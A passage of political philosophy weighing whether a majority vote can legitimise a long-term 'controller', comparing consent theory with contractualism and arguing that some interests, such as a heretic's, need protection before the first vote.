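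The losers could object that they never agreed to let a majority decide, which for Simmons is enough to show that the controller has no right to rule them. A democrat would reply that this is true of most citizens of most countries. But people who lose a national election can usually try again in four or five years, and some of them can emigrate. If the controller's term lasted 30 years, a person would have about two votes in her adult life, and she could not move beyond its reach. She could also object to the choice on the ballot, because voters who must accept the solver's policy or go back to a dangerous race may approve terms they would have rejected if they could have proposed others.

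Gregg could make every one of these complaints, and so could a heretic whom the majority had voted to punish. On the consent view, they are in the same position because neither has agreed. A contractualist would distinguish them, because the heretic can give everyone a good reason not to torture him, while Gregg has no reason for torture that the heretic could accept. Counting votes doesn't reveal this difference, so the founders would have to protect the heretic by putting some interests beyond the majority's reach. They would have to choose those interests before the first vote, so that vote could not have authorised the choice, though later votes might confirm or amend it.
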